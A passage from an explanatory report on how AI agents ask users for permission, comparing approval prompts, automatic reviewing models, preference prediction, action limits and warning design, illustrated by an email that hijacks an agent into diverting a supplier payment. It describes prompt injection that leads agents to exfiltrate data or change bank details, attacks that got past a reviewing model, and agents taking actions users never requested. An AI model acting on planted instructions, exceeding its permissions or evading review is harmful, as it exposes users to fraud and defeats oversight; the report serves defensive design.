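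It isn't clear why people with their own rules approved more. Some of the difference could arise because people who chose "never" saw no prompts, which left more permissive users to answer them, but this can't explain the whole gap. When the assistant needed approval to post publicly that the user was travelling, 15 of the 31 people prompted agreed. Even if the other four in the group had all refused, 43% would have approved, compared with 21% of those asked to approve every action and 30% of those with model review. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

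On this script, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user and let eight of the 11 necessary ones run, so overreach actions in this group went ahead only when a person approved them. If the software had blocked every action the model referred, no overreach would have occurred, but the assistant couldn't have booked the user's ride to the airport or deleted two unneeded items. Yan had the model judge each action only once, so this result is weak evidence of how often such a reviewer would be wrong elsewhere.

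Users may welcome some overreach, so not every approval was a mistake. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight. Excluding that action, approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as before. But some people did act against their earlier wishes. In 56 cases, a participant was asked to approve a kind of action they had said before the task that the assistant should never take, and in 24 of them the participant approved.

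The study had no attacker, and its prompts described each action in plain language, so the blocking rates can't show how people would handle a hijacked action with misleading details. Participants had no real money or data at stake. Yan assigned people randomly at first but later added participants only to the group with its own rules. Among the 94 people from the randomised stage, that group still blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved everything, although it had only 16 members. Yan worked alone, without access to an ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review.

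A standing rule also depends on software identifying which actions it covers. Yan built a separate program that uses a language model to determine from each tool's description whether it lets an agent spend, send, delete and so on. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. It classified tools by their general description, so it couldn't distinguish a payment to Harlow's old account from one to the criminal's.

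Programmers often allow too much in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking for approval. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

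### Constant prompts or hidden review

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users control an agent's permissions. Three aims are common among the proposals: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgment. Each system addresses at least one aim, but none fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

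They also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT in both its chat mode and its agent mode, which controls a remote browser. These products tended either to ask the user for approval constantly or to review actions automatically in a way that users could barely see or control.

ChatGPT's chat mode prompted the user before every action that needed a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. They also found no permission settings for agent mode's remote browser, where ChatGPT opened Gmail without prompting the user. Codex had a clearly labelled setting for automatic review, but it applied to every tool in the session.

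The Claude chatbot let users set actions to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner chose "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created one without asking, and the browser's log listed the action as requiring no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Creating a draft does little harm, and the sorting procedure above would allow it without approval. But a user who selects "Needs approval" can reasonably expect a prompt, and she may rely on that setting for actions that matter more.

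Several products have since moved towards automatic review. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. On October 22 it announced that most Claude apps would follow a week later. The reviewing model is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

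Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, added a similar option in November. It applies the user's own rules first, and a model then reviews any action they don't cover (Giri and Raina, *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, 2026). The model approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user. Some newer agents still rely on approval prompts. Duet, a work agent in limited preview since October, needs approval before certain actions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026).

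These changes reduce the number of prompts but only partly address Michael and Roesner's complaint about hidden review. Claude Code's users can turn auto mode off and add actions that it must never approve. Within those limits, a model still decides case by case which actions are dangerous.

Anthropic justifies the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers doing programming work. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so having them check everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

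This is strong evidence that those testers were poor reviewers, but it doesn't show how well calibrated the model is. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk. Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching requests when they decided on every action, probably in part because they had been told to supervise and more than a third of the requests were overreaching. How well people review depends heavily on what they are doing and how often something is wrong.

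Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to get past the reviewer. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

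### Predicting what the user would allow

Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer some permission prompts for her. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, showed 205 people situations in which an assistant wanted to share personal data with a tool, such as a travel-booking service. Participants could choose to always share the data, share it this time only, withhold it this time only, or never share it.

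Wu and colleagues then built a system that predicts these decisions from a person's earlier answers and those of people with similar preferences. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only its most confident predictions, but those covered 26% of requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest.

The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because people had agreed to share in 69% of the decisions that Wu and colleagues used for testing, so a system that always said yes would have been right that often. Their system was right 66.9% of the time without any of the user's past decisions, and 77.7% of the time with a few of them. The test also left out every answer that applied only once. Those made up more than half of all answers on average, and were probably the ones people were least certain about.

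Some wrong predictions are more serious than others. The system would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold permanently, and nobody can take back a passport number once a dishonest tool has it. Wu and colleagues suggest that designers let the system make fewer automatic decisions so that it makes fewer mistakes of this kind. Designers could also rule out automatic decisions for types of data on which people's preferences differ widely, such as account credentials.

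Even a system that perfectly predicted a user's decisions would repeat the user's mistakes. Participants shared data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed a task required it. The study didn't cover payments, but the same weakness would matter for the Harlow invoice. The office manager has approved payments to Harlow for years, so a system that had learned from her past approvals might well approve this one too.

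### Limiting what the agent can do

Prompts, reviewing models and predictions all rely on a person or a model judging each request correctly. OpenAI argues that designers should also limit the damage when that judgment fails, and compares an agent to a customer-service representative who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer expects that some customers will succeed in getting money by lying about a missing refund or threatening the representative, so its systems limit the refunds each customer can receive and flag emails that may be phishing. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human employee should have in the agent's position and building the same ones.

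A careful firm wouldn't let a new clerk change a supplier's bank details and then pay that supplier without anyone else checking. It could restrict the agent in the same way by letting it schedule payments only to accounts already on file and giving it no way to edit them. A hidden command in the Harlow email could then make the agent request a change of account but not carry it out. The restriction works even if the agent, the reviewing model and the office manager all treat the email as genuine.

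Limits on what an agent may do without approval also save the user's attention. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats attention as a scarce resource and recommends such limits so that people deal only with decisions that need human judgment, but it doesn't test the idea. Some programmers already work this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that setting controls before the agent starts was one of four ways the developers oversaw it.

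The main objection is that which actions are acceptable depends on the user and the context. Michael and Roesner give the example of a product that refuses to send passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a customer who uses a specialist travel agency and too lax for someone who never wants to share her passport details.

Yan's script has a similar problem. The user needed a $35 ride to the airport but hadn't asked for a $12 insurance policy or a $25 lounge pass. Any limit on single purchases high enough to allow the ride would also allow both extras. To tell the ride from the extras, the software has to know what the user asked for, which usually requires a model or a person to judge the request.

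Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxes, isolated environments that prevent an agent from taking dangerous actions, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Users may turn off controls they find too troublesome. In one week, 13.4% of Kiro's command-line sessions started with all approval prompts disabled.

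Asking users about a whole plan may make better use of their knowledge than asking about each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many of those plans because they prefer a different approach, not because of safety, but they do seem to engage more with plans. A plan that the user approves before the agent opens any outside email is also safer, because an attacker can't yet have influenced it.

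Suppose the office manager approves a plan to pay this week's open invoices to the accounts on file. The plan doesn't include changing Harlow's account, so the software can hold that change without deciding whether the email is genuine. If she phones Harlow and confirms the new account is theirs, she can allow this one change, and the restriction still applies to every other supplier.

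## Deciding what an approval prompt should show

An approval prompt can help the office manager stop a harmful action only if it gives her a reason to doubt that action, and many prompts don't. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 could pause during a task to ask for approval. The barest prompts show little more than "Allow this action?", which Wang and colleagues say leaves users essentially guessing.

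Many programming agents show the raw command that needs approval. Programmers can often judge it, but most other people can't. The most informative displays in the survey were plans and before-and-after views of edited files. Products use these for approving whole plans and file edits, not for the single commands that make up most everyday prompts.

Even an exact description of the action may not be enough, because the evidence that it is harmful can lie several steps earlier.

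### Violations that only the history reveals

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a firm's supplier invoices and reports to an outside auditor. The user tells it to share "summary totals only", but planted instructions in a vendor's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has already allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

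Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier events or to the material that went into a file. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is evident from the proposed action and its details.

The Harlow fraud could take either form. If the office manager has told the agent to pay only accounts on file and it asks to pay one that isn't, the prompt can reveal the violation by showing the account number and whether it is on file. But if the agent has already replaced the number in Harlow's record, the next prompt could truthfully read "Pay Harlow Packaging $4,180 to the account on file?" even though the money would go to the criminal. To see the problem, the office manager would need to know that the account on file changed that morning because of an email.

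### Four prompts compared

Hossain and colleagues tested how much of this history people need and whether it helps to organise it for them. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four types of prompt. After two practice rounds, everyone approved or denied 12 proposed actions, six harmless and six that violated the user's instructions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps. This produced 960 decisions, 240 for each type of prompt.

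| | Basic prompt | Exact details | Event log | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | A short description of the action | The exact details of the action as well | The user's restriction and every earlier event as well, in time order | The same facts as the log, with their combined consequence stated and linked to the events behind it |
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
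| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the basic prompt and the event log. They fell by another 8.3 points when the prompt organised the same facts around the consequence, but this second fall is much less certain. Adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios gave an estimated fall of 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit from better organisation, no benefit or slight harm.

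The gain in comprehension over the log is similarly uncertain. The evidence that people decided faster is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). Designers therefore have good reason to show the relevant history, but the benefit of putting effort into arranging it is plausible but unproven.

Legitimate approvals fell far less than unsafe ones, so participants weren't simply refusing more of everything. But they took more than twice as long with the log as with the basic prompt, and found the work considerably more demanding. Hossain and colleagues say they can't rule out that the consequence statement reduced legitimate approvals by more than five points compared with the log.

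The event log added the user's restriction and the history together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Participants were judging scenarios that the researchers had written, and the two simpler prompts didn't show the restriction. A real user would have set the restriction herself and might remember it, so those prompts could do somewhat better in practice. But half of the requests were violations, and participants knew their job was to review the requests. A busy office manager who rarely sees a harmful request may read less carefully.

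Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. In the 12-step scenarios, they approved 13 of 60 when the prompt stated the consequence and 20 of 60 when it showed the log. But for violations that depended on several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either prompt. These groups are small and overlap. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a short step-by-step explanation might work better.

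### Finding the consequence automatically

In the experiment, every consequence statement was correct. A real product has to work out the consequence itself, so Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent actually does and which files or messages went into each new file. They tested it on 120 scripted cases in which an agent was about to violate the user's instructions. The monitor detected 107, missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to judge the other six. It raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless cases.

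The monitor also depended on the history. It normally detected 86% of cumulative violations, but only 60% when the researchers removed its links between files and their sources. Without the user's restriction, it detected only 38%, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15. A generic warning that an action involves sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for checking the action against what the user asked for.

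When the software blocked every action that the monitor flagged or couldn't assess, two small language models carried out violations in 13 of 240 attacked runs, compared with 110 without blocking. Blocking also reduced the number of harmless runs they completed from 214 to 206 of 240. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software handle clear violations and asking people about uncertain cases, with a prompt that states which evidence is missing. Such cases could be common in real products, whose records are often incomplete. When the researchers withheld part of the record and blocked every uncertain action, the agent completed only 77% of the harmless runs.

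Other work also suggests that software can assemble the relevant history. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as monitors of programming agents. The monitors had to find consequential decisions that the user should check, such as a clean-up that deleted saved data the user needed. In most settings, they did better when software first grouped the evidence by activity and kept a link to each source. The grouping doesn't use a language model. The study tested AI monitors, not people, but the same software could select the few earlier events that belong in a prompt.

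### Faster checking and false confidence

An organised display can also make people overconfident, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in the studies described earlier. They tested several versions of an agent's trace (the record of its steps that a user can review) on employees of a large technology company.

In the initial study, people used the agent with its ordinary trace, a long list of actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

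The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, averaging almost nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for each of the others.

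The ranking is tentative because each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. Participants' comments help explain the ranking. The flowchart encouraged people to accept an answer because the process looked reasonable, while the checklist drew their attention to whether the result met the requirements. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find.

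In the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. With this interface, 37 of people's 48 judgments of the agent's answers were correct (77.1%), compared with 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace (72.9%). People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace, but the confidence interval for this difference also includes zero.

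Confidence changed more. People who mistook a wrong answer for a right one rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The new interface's green ticks may have contributed. They were based on the agent's own trace, so they appeared even beside requirements that the agent wrongly reported as complete. A green tick beside "Supplier verified" in an approval prompt could have the same effect if the agent had based it only on what the email said.

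These participants were mostly checking finished answers rather than deciding whether to let an action run. Reviewing the work earlier may catch more errors. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people used both an ordinary spreadsheet agent and one that divided its work into steps they could inspect and change. With the second, they caught errors that a review at the end would have missed. An office manager can't inspect every step of an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls, so this approach suits a few important decisions better than a whole week's email.

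### Four principles for the text

The prompt that did best in Hossain and colleagues' experiment follows four principles:

- Quote the user's restriction exactly, so that she compares the action with what she asked for and not with a vague memory of it.
- Show the exact action, including the tool, the file or account, and the recipient. If any of these change after she approves, the software should check again.
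- State the combined consequence of the action and the steps that led to it. In the auditor example, the prompt explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor.
- Link each claim to the evidence for it, and say so where evidence is missing.

The text must come from a trusted record of what happened, not from the agent's own account.

In the experiment, the prompt showed the consequence but left participants to decide whether it broke the restriction. This kept the comparison with the event log fair, because a verdict would have given participants a fact that the log lacked. A product doesn't have that constraint, so if software can establish that an account isn't on file, the prompt can show that the payment conflicts with the user's instruction. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether such a statement helps, or whether people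 would notice if it were wrong.

Links are useful only if they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to check or when correct answers paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that earlier explanations often failed because they saved too little effort.

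A link to the agent's full log saves the office manager almost no work, since she would still have to find the relevant email. If the link opens the email at the sentence requesting the new account, she can check the request in a few seconds.

A fluent explanation without evidence may be worse than no explanation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI responses. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

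But a source is only useful to people who open it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* found that even random citations raised trust, but that people who checked the citations reported less trust than those who didn't. Checking may have revealed problems, or people who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check. Either way, designers shouldn't rely on people opening links. The prompt itself should show the decisive facts, with the link included for confirmation.

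### Two prompts for the Harlow payment

Suppose the office manager told her agent to pay this week's invoices to the accounts on file. After reading the Harlow email, it proposes to change the account and pay the invoice. A poor prompt would be:

> Update supplier details and pay Harlow Packaging $4,180?
>
> Allow / Deny

The supplier and the amount are correct, and "update supplier details" could mean a new postcode. A better prompt would be:

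> **Harlow Packaging's bank account would change**
>
> You asked: "Pay this week's invoices to the accounts on file."
>
> Proposed change: replace the account ending 2207 with one ending 9315, then pay $4,180 on Friday.
>
> Consequence: this payment and all later ones to Harlow would go to an account you have never paid.
>
> Source: an email received today, from a domain that has never written to you before. [Open the request] [Compare with earlier emails]
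>
> Not confirmed: there is no record of anyone checking this change with Harlow.
>
> Before you approve: call Harlow on 555-0142, the number in your records since 2021. Don't use the number in the email.
>
> This approval would cover only this change. You can restore the old account, but you may not be able to recover a payment once it is sent.
>
> Keep the old account / Hold the invoice while I check / Harlow confirmed by phone

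Quoting her instruction lets her see the conflict immediately. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it added the restriction and the history at the same time.

The prompt shows both account numbers because people often fail to notice a wrong one when it is shown alone. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied online banking systems that ask customers to confirm each transaction through a separate channel, in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*. Some banks texted customers the account number and a code to copy. Customers failed to notice when the number differed from that of the account they meant to pay. Software can easily compare the numbers, so the heading shows that the number has changed instead of leaving her to spot it.

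The consequence line mentions later payments because she might otherwise think she was deciding about only one invoice. The source line gives two facts she would otherwise have had to search for, with links to check them. Neither fact proves fraud, since a real supplier might have changed domains, so the prompt also states what remains unconfirmed.

She can't tell from the screen whether the new account belongs to Harlow, so the prompt gives her the phone number already on file for an independent check, following the advice in the NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Payment Diversion Fraud*. For large sums, Report Fraud's *Mandate fraud*, a page of British police advice, also suggests sending a small test payment and confirming that the intended recipient received it. The test works only if she asks Harlow on the trusted number, because a criminal would also confirm that the money had arrived.

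The software should take the phone number from a version of Harlow's record that is older than the email. If the agent can edit supplier records, it may have replaced the phone number along with the account number, and the prompt would then direct her to the criminal.

Where a bank can check the recipient's name, the prompt could also show the result. British banks use Confirmation of Payee, which compares the recipient's name with the account details when someone starts a payment (Payment Systems Regulator, *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17*, 2025). If the two differ, the prompt could say "The bank's records show a different name for this account." A mismatch would be a strong reason to stop, but a match would be weaker evidence that the recipient is genuine, because a criminal could register a company with a similar name, as a researcher did to obtain the "Stripe, Inc." certificate.

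The lines about scope and reversal address things users say they care about. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, concludes that people want to know whether an action matches their intention, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Users can't safely assume that permission is temporary. Michael and Roesner found that once they had given Claude Cowork access to a folder, they couldn't revoke that access within the app. New sessions didn't inherit it, but old sessions kept it if the user reopened them.

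The buttons offer more than a yes or no because the right response is often to wait. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' initial study wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval. The "Harlow confirmed by phone" button also reminds the office manager to call first, although she could press it without calling. A firm that wanted more assurance could require a second employee to record the call.

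Nobody has tested this prompt, and it is too long for routine actions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took about 17 seconds longer with a prompt that included the consequence than with the basic prompt. That delay is small for one bank account change a week, but it would add up to nearly an hour if the agent asked 200 times.

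## Deciding when a warning should interrupt

The detailed prompt for the Harlow payment suits a rare and serious decision, so a designer also has to decide which dangers justify interrupting the user. A passive warning tells the user that something may be dangerous but lets her carry on working, while an active warning interrupts her and requires a response. Most of the evidence about both kinds comes from web browsers.

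A warning can fail at several stages. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) distinguish these stages using a model by the warning researcher Wogalter. The user has to notice the warning, look at it long enough to take it in, understand it, believe it, feel motivated to act, and then act. The user also needs a safe option that is easy to find. The office manager might notice a red label beside the Harlow summary and understand that it means possible fraud, but pay anyway because she has dealt with Harlow for years.

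### Phishing warnings in a shopping study

Egelman and colleagues invited 60 people to a laboratory for what they said was a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers posed as the shop and sent an email saying the order would be cancelled unless the buyer followed a link. All but two participants clicked at least one of these links.

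The browser they normally used determined what they saw next. Firefox dimmed the phishing page and placed a box over it that let them leave or continue. Internet Explorer had an active warning that replaced the whole page and a passive warning that appeared as a small box with no choices. A fourth group used older browsers that showed no warning.

| | Firefox, active | Internet Explorer, active | Internet Explorer, passive | No warning |
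|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Clicked a phishing link | 20 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Noticed a warning | 20 | 19 | 8 | – |
| Read a warning in full | 13 | 10 | 3 | – |
| Understood what it meant | 17 | 10 | 3 | – |
| Thought they had seen it before | 4 | 10 | 5 | – |
| Gave details to a phishing site | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning was no better than none. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user had started typing by then, a keystroke dismissed it. Six of the ten people in that group missed it at least once this way.

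Interrupting people wasn't enough either. Egelman and colleagues report that 79% of participants heeded the active warnings. Everyone in the Firefox group did, but only about half of those who saw Internet Explorer's warning did. Internet Explorer used a similar page for minor problems such as expired certificates, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it. One said, "Oh, I always ignore those." Nearly everyone who ignored a warning said they didn't trust it. Two people trusted the warning but ignored it because they reasoned that a site couldn't be very dangerous if the browser still offered to open it.

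The comparison between browsers wasn't randomised, although the groups were similar in age and internet use. Every warning was also correct, so the study can't show whether the Firefox users would have left a harmless site just as readily.

Two people in the Internet Explorer group closed the warning without reading it, went back to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times before concluding that the site was broken. They were safe because closing the window also closed the phishing page. Egelman and colleagues call this failing safely. In Firefox, clicking the warning's X opened the phishing site, though nobody in the study was phished this way.

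The active warnings also made some people look for evidence. Eleven Firefox users went back to the web address or the email, and several found something wrong. But a few Internet Explorer users looked at the false address and decided it was genuine.

About a third of the people who heeded a warning and left the site still believed the email was real, so they expected the shop to cancel their order. Relayed deception could lead to a similar misunderstanding. If an agent's software blocks the payment to Harlow's supposed new account without telling the office manager that the email may be fraudulent, she may assume that the payment system is broken and make the transfer through her own bank.

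### Certificate warnings and false alarms

A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the real site. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the server is just set up incorrectly. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an experiment by Sunshine and colleagues (2009) in which 100 people saw these warnings while looking up information. On their bank's website, 90% dismissed the warning in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, compared with 55% in Firefox 3. On a university library's site, 95% dismissed it in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3. Yet when Sunshine and colleagues surveyed 409 people, fewer than half said they would continue to a site after such a warning.

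Laboratory rates may be too high. When other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by measuring 25.4 million warnings during ordinary browsing in spring and early summer 2013, using data from people who had agreed to share it. The table shows the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to proceed.

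| Warning about | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning relied on a Google list of dangerous sites, whose false alarms were so rare that Akhawe and Felt treat them as negligible. People who dismissed these warnings were nearly always making a mistake. But certificate warnings were often false alarms. Earlier research had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered one because they were set up incorrectly. Many of the people counted in Chrome's 70.2% may therefore have been right to continue, and we can't tell from that figure how many ignored a real attack.

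Some of the difference between the browsers' click-through rates also arises because Firefox could store a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, whereas Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site with a faulty certificate but visits another nine times. The same behaviour would give her a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

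The share of Chrome's malware warnings that users clicked through varied from week to week, between 11.2% and 24.9%. Akhawe and Felt suspect that this was because well-known sites sometimes accidentally loaded adverts from dangerous sources. Chrome then blocked the whole page and warned the user, who might not believe that a site she trusted was dangerous. Firefox blocked only the harmful part and showed her the rest without a warning. An agent's software can often block hidden instructions in an otherwise ordinary email in the same way.

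### Changing what people do without improving what they understand

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). They replaced the technical text with one short sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. They also made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". They call this opinionated design because it uses the appearance of the choices to recommend one of them.

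For a month in 2014, researchers randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to one of four warnings. They measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people didn't continue.

| Text | Design | Warnings shown | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

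The new text alone made almost no difference, but the new design raised adherence by 26 percentage points. When Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% in January 2015. These rates are more than a decade old, so they are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many people heed a browser warning today.

People didn't understand the new warning much better. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues asked people to choose which of two things might happen if someone ignored the error while checking email. A hacker might read the email, which was correct, or the computer might get malware. With the old text, 37.7% answered correctly, and with the new text 49.2% did, about the same as guessing. Only 18% knew which information was at risk on a bank's website, whichever text they read.

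Felt and colleagues couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms, so their design may have made people more cautious without making them better at recognizing real attacks. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 certificate warnings concern real attacks and people leave at the same rate whether or not there is an attack. The new design would then stop about 3 more dangerous visits and 271 more harmless ones. That may be a good tradeoff for certificates, because a user who leaves a harmless site loses little. It would be a worse tradeoff for an agent that needs approval for hundreds of legitimate payments.

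Hiding the risky option probably contributed something, but the evidence about extra clicks is mixed. Felt and colleagues cite 2–15% improvements in adherence from such obstacles. But in 2013, Chrome's users dismissed its phishing warning twice as often as Firefox's users dismissed theirs, even though Chrome's took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and that another click doesn't change their minds.

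### Warnings about files and links

Rewriting a warning about a file didn't help either. In *Don't work. Can't work?*, Krol, Moroz and Sasse (2012) had 120 people bring their own laptops to try out a tool that summarised academic articles. One article triggered a warning about downloading a PDF. Everyone noticed it, but 98 people (81.7%) downloaded the file anyway. A longer, specific warning worked no better than a short, generic one.

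The participants explained that they had seen many false alarms and thought they could recognise a dangerous file. Some didn't believe a PDF could infect a computer, and others relied on their antivirus software. The warning got their attention but failed at the belief stage of Wogalter's model. An office manager who has opened hundreds of PDF invoices has the same reason to dismiss such a warning.

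Email warnings can appear before the user reaches a dangerous site. In *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) asked 701 people to check whether the links in ten emails worked. Three of the emails contained a phishing link. Depending on the group, people saw no warning, a banner at the top of the email, a browser warning after clicking, or a warning beside the link that showed the link's real address. The warnings beside the link reduced clicks more than the banner did. Showing them all the time worked about as well as showing them only when the user moved the mouse over the link.

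The most effective version also disabled the original link, so that anyone who wanted to continue had to click the real address inside the warning. This delays users only briefly when the link is harmless, and it makes them look at a fraudulent address before they can open it.

In a later experiment with 1,320 people, reported in *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues compared this technique with making people wait two to five seconds before they could click. Disabling the link reduced clicks more than the delay did, and combining the two worked best. But the combination also reduced clicks on a harmless link that the software had flagged by mistake, so at least part of the effect was general caution.

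### Four rules and the evidence for agents

These studies support four rules for warnings. Designers should interrupt rarely, make the safe choice the default, name the specific danger, and place the warning where the user decides. The table shows how far studies of AI agents support each rule.

| Rule | Evidence from agent studies | Status for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt rarely | Yan's groups saw different numbers of prompts, but they also had different controls | Inferred |
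| Make the safe choice the default | None of the agent experiments described so far compared defaults | Inferred |
| Name the specific danger | Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals when people saw the user's restriction and the relevant history | Supported for facts about the case, not for wording |
| Place the warning at the decision | In HAT-Lab, a reminder beside every response did better than a notice at the start | Weakly supported, because the groups may not have been comparable |

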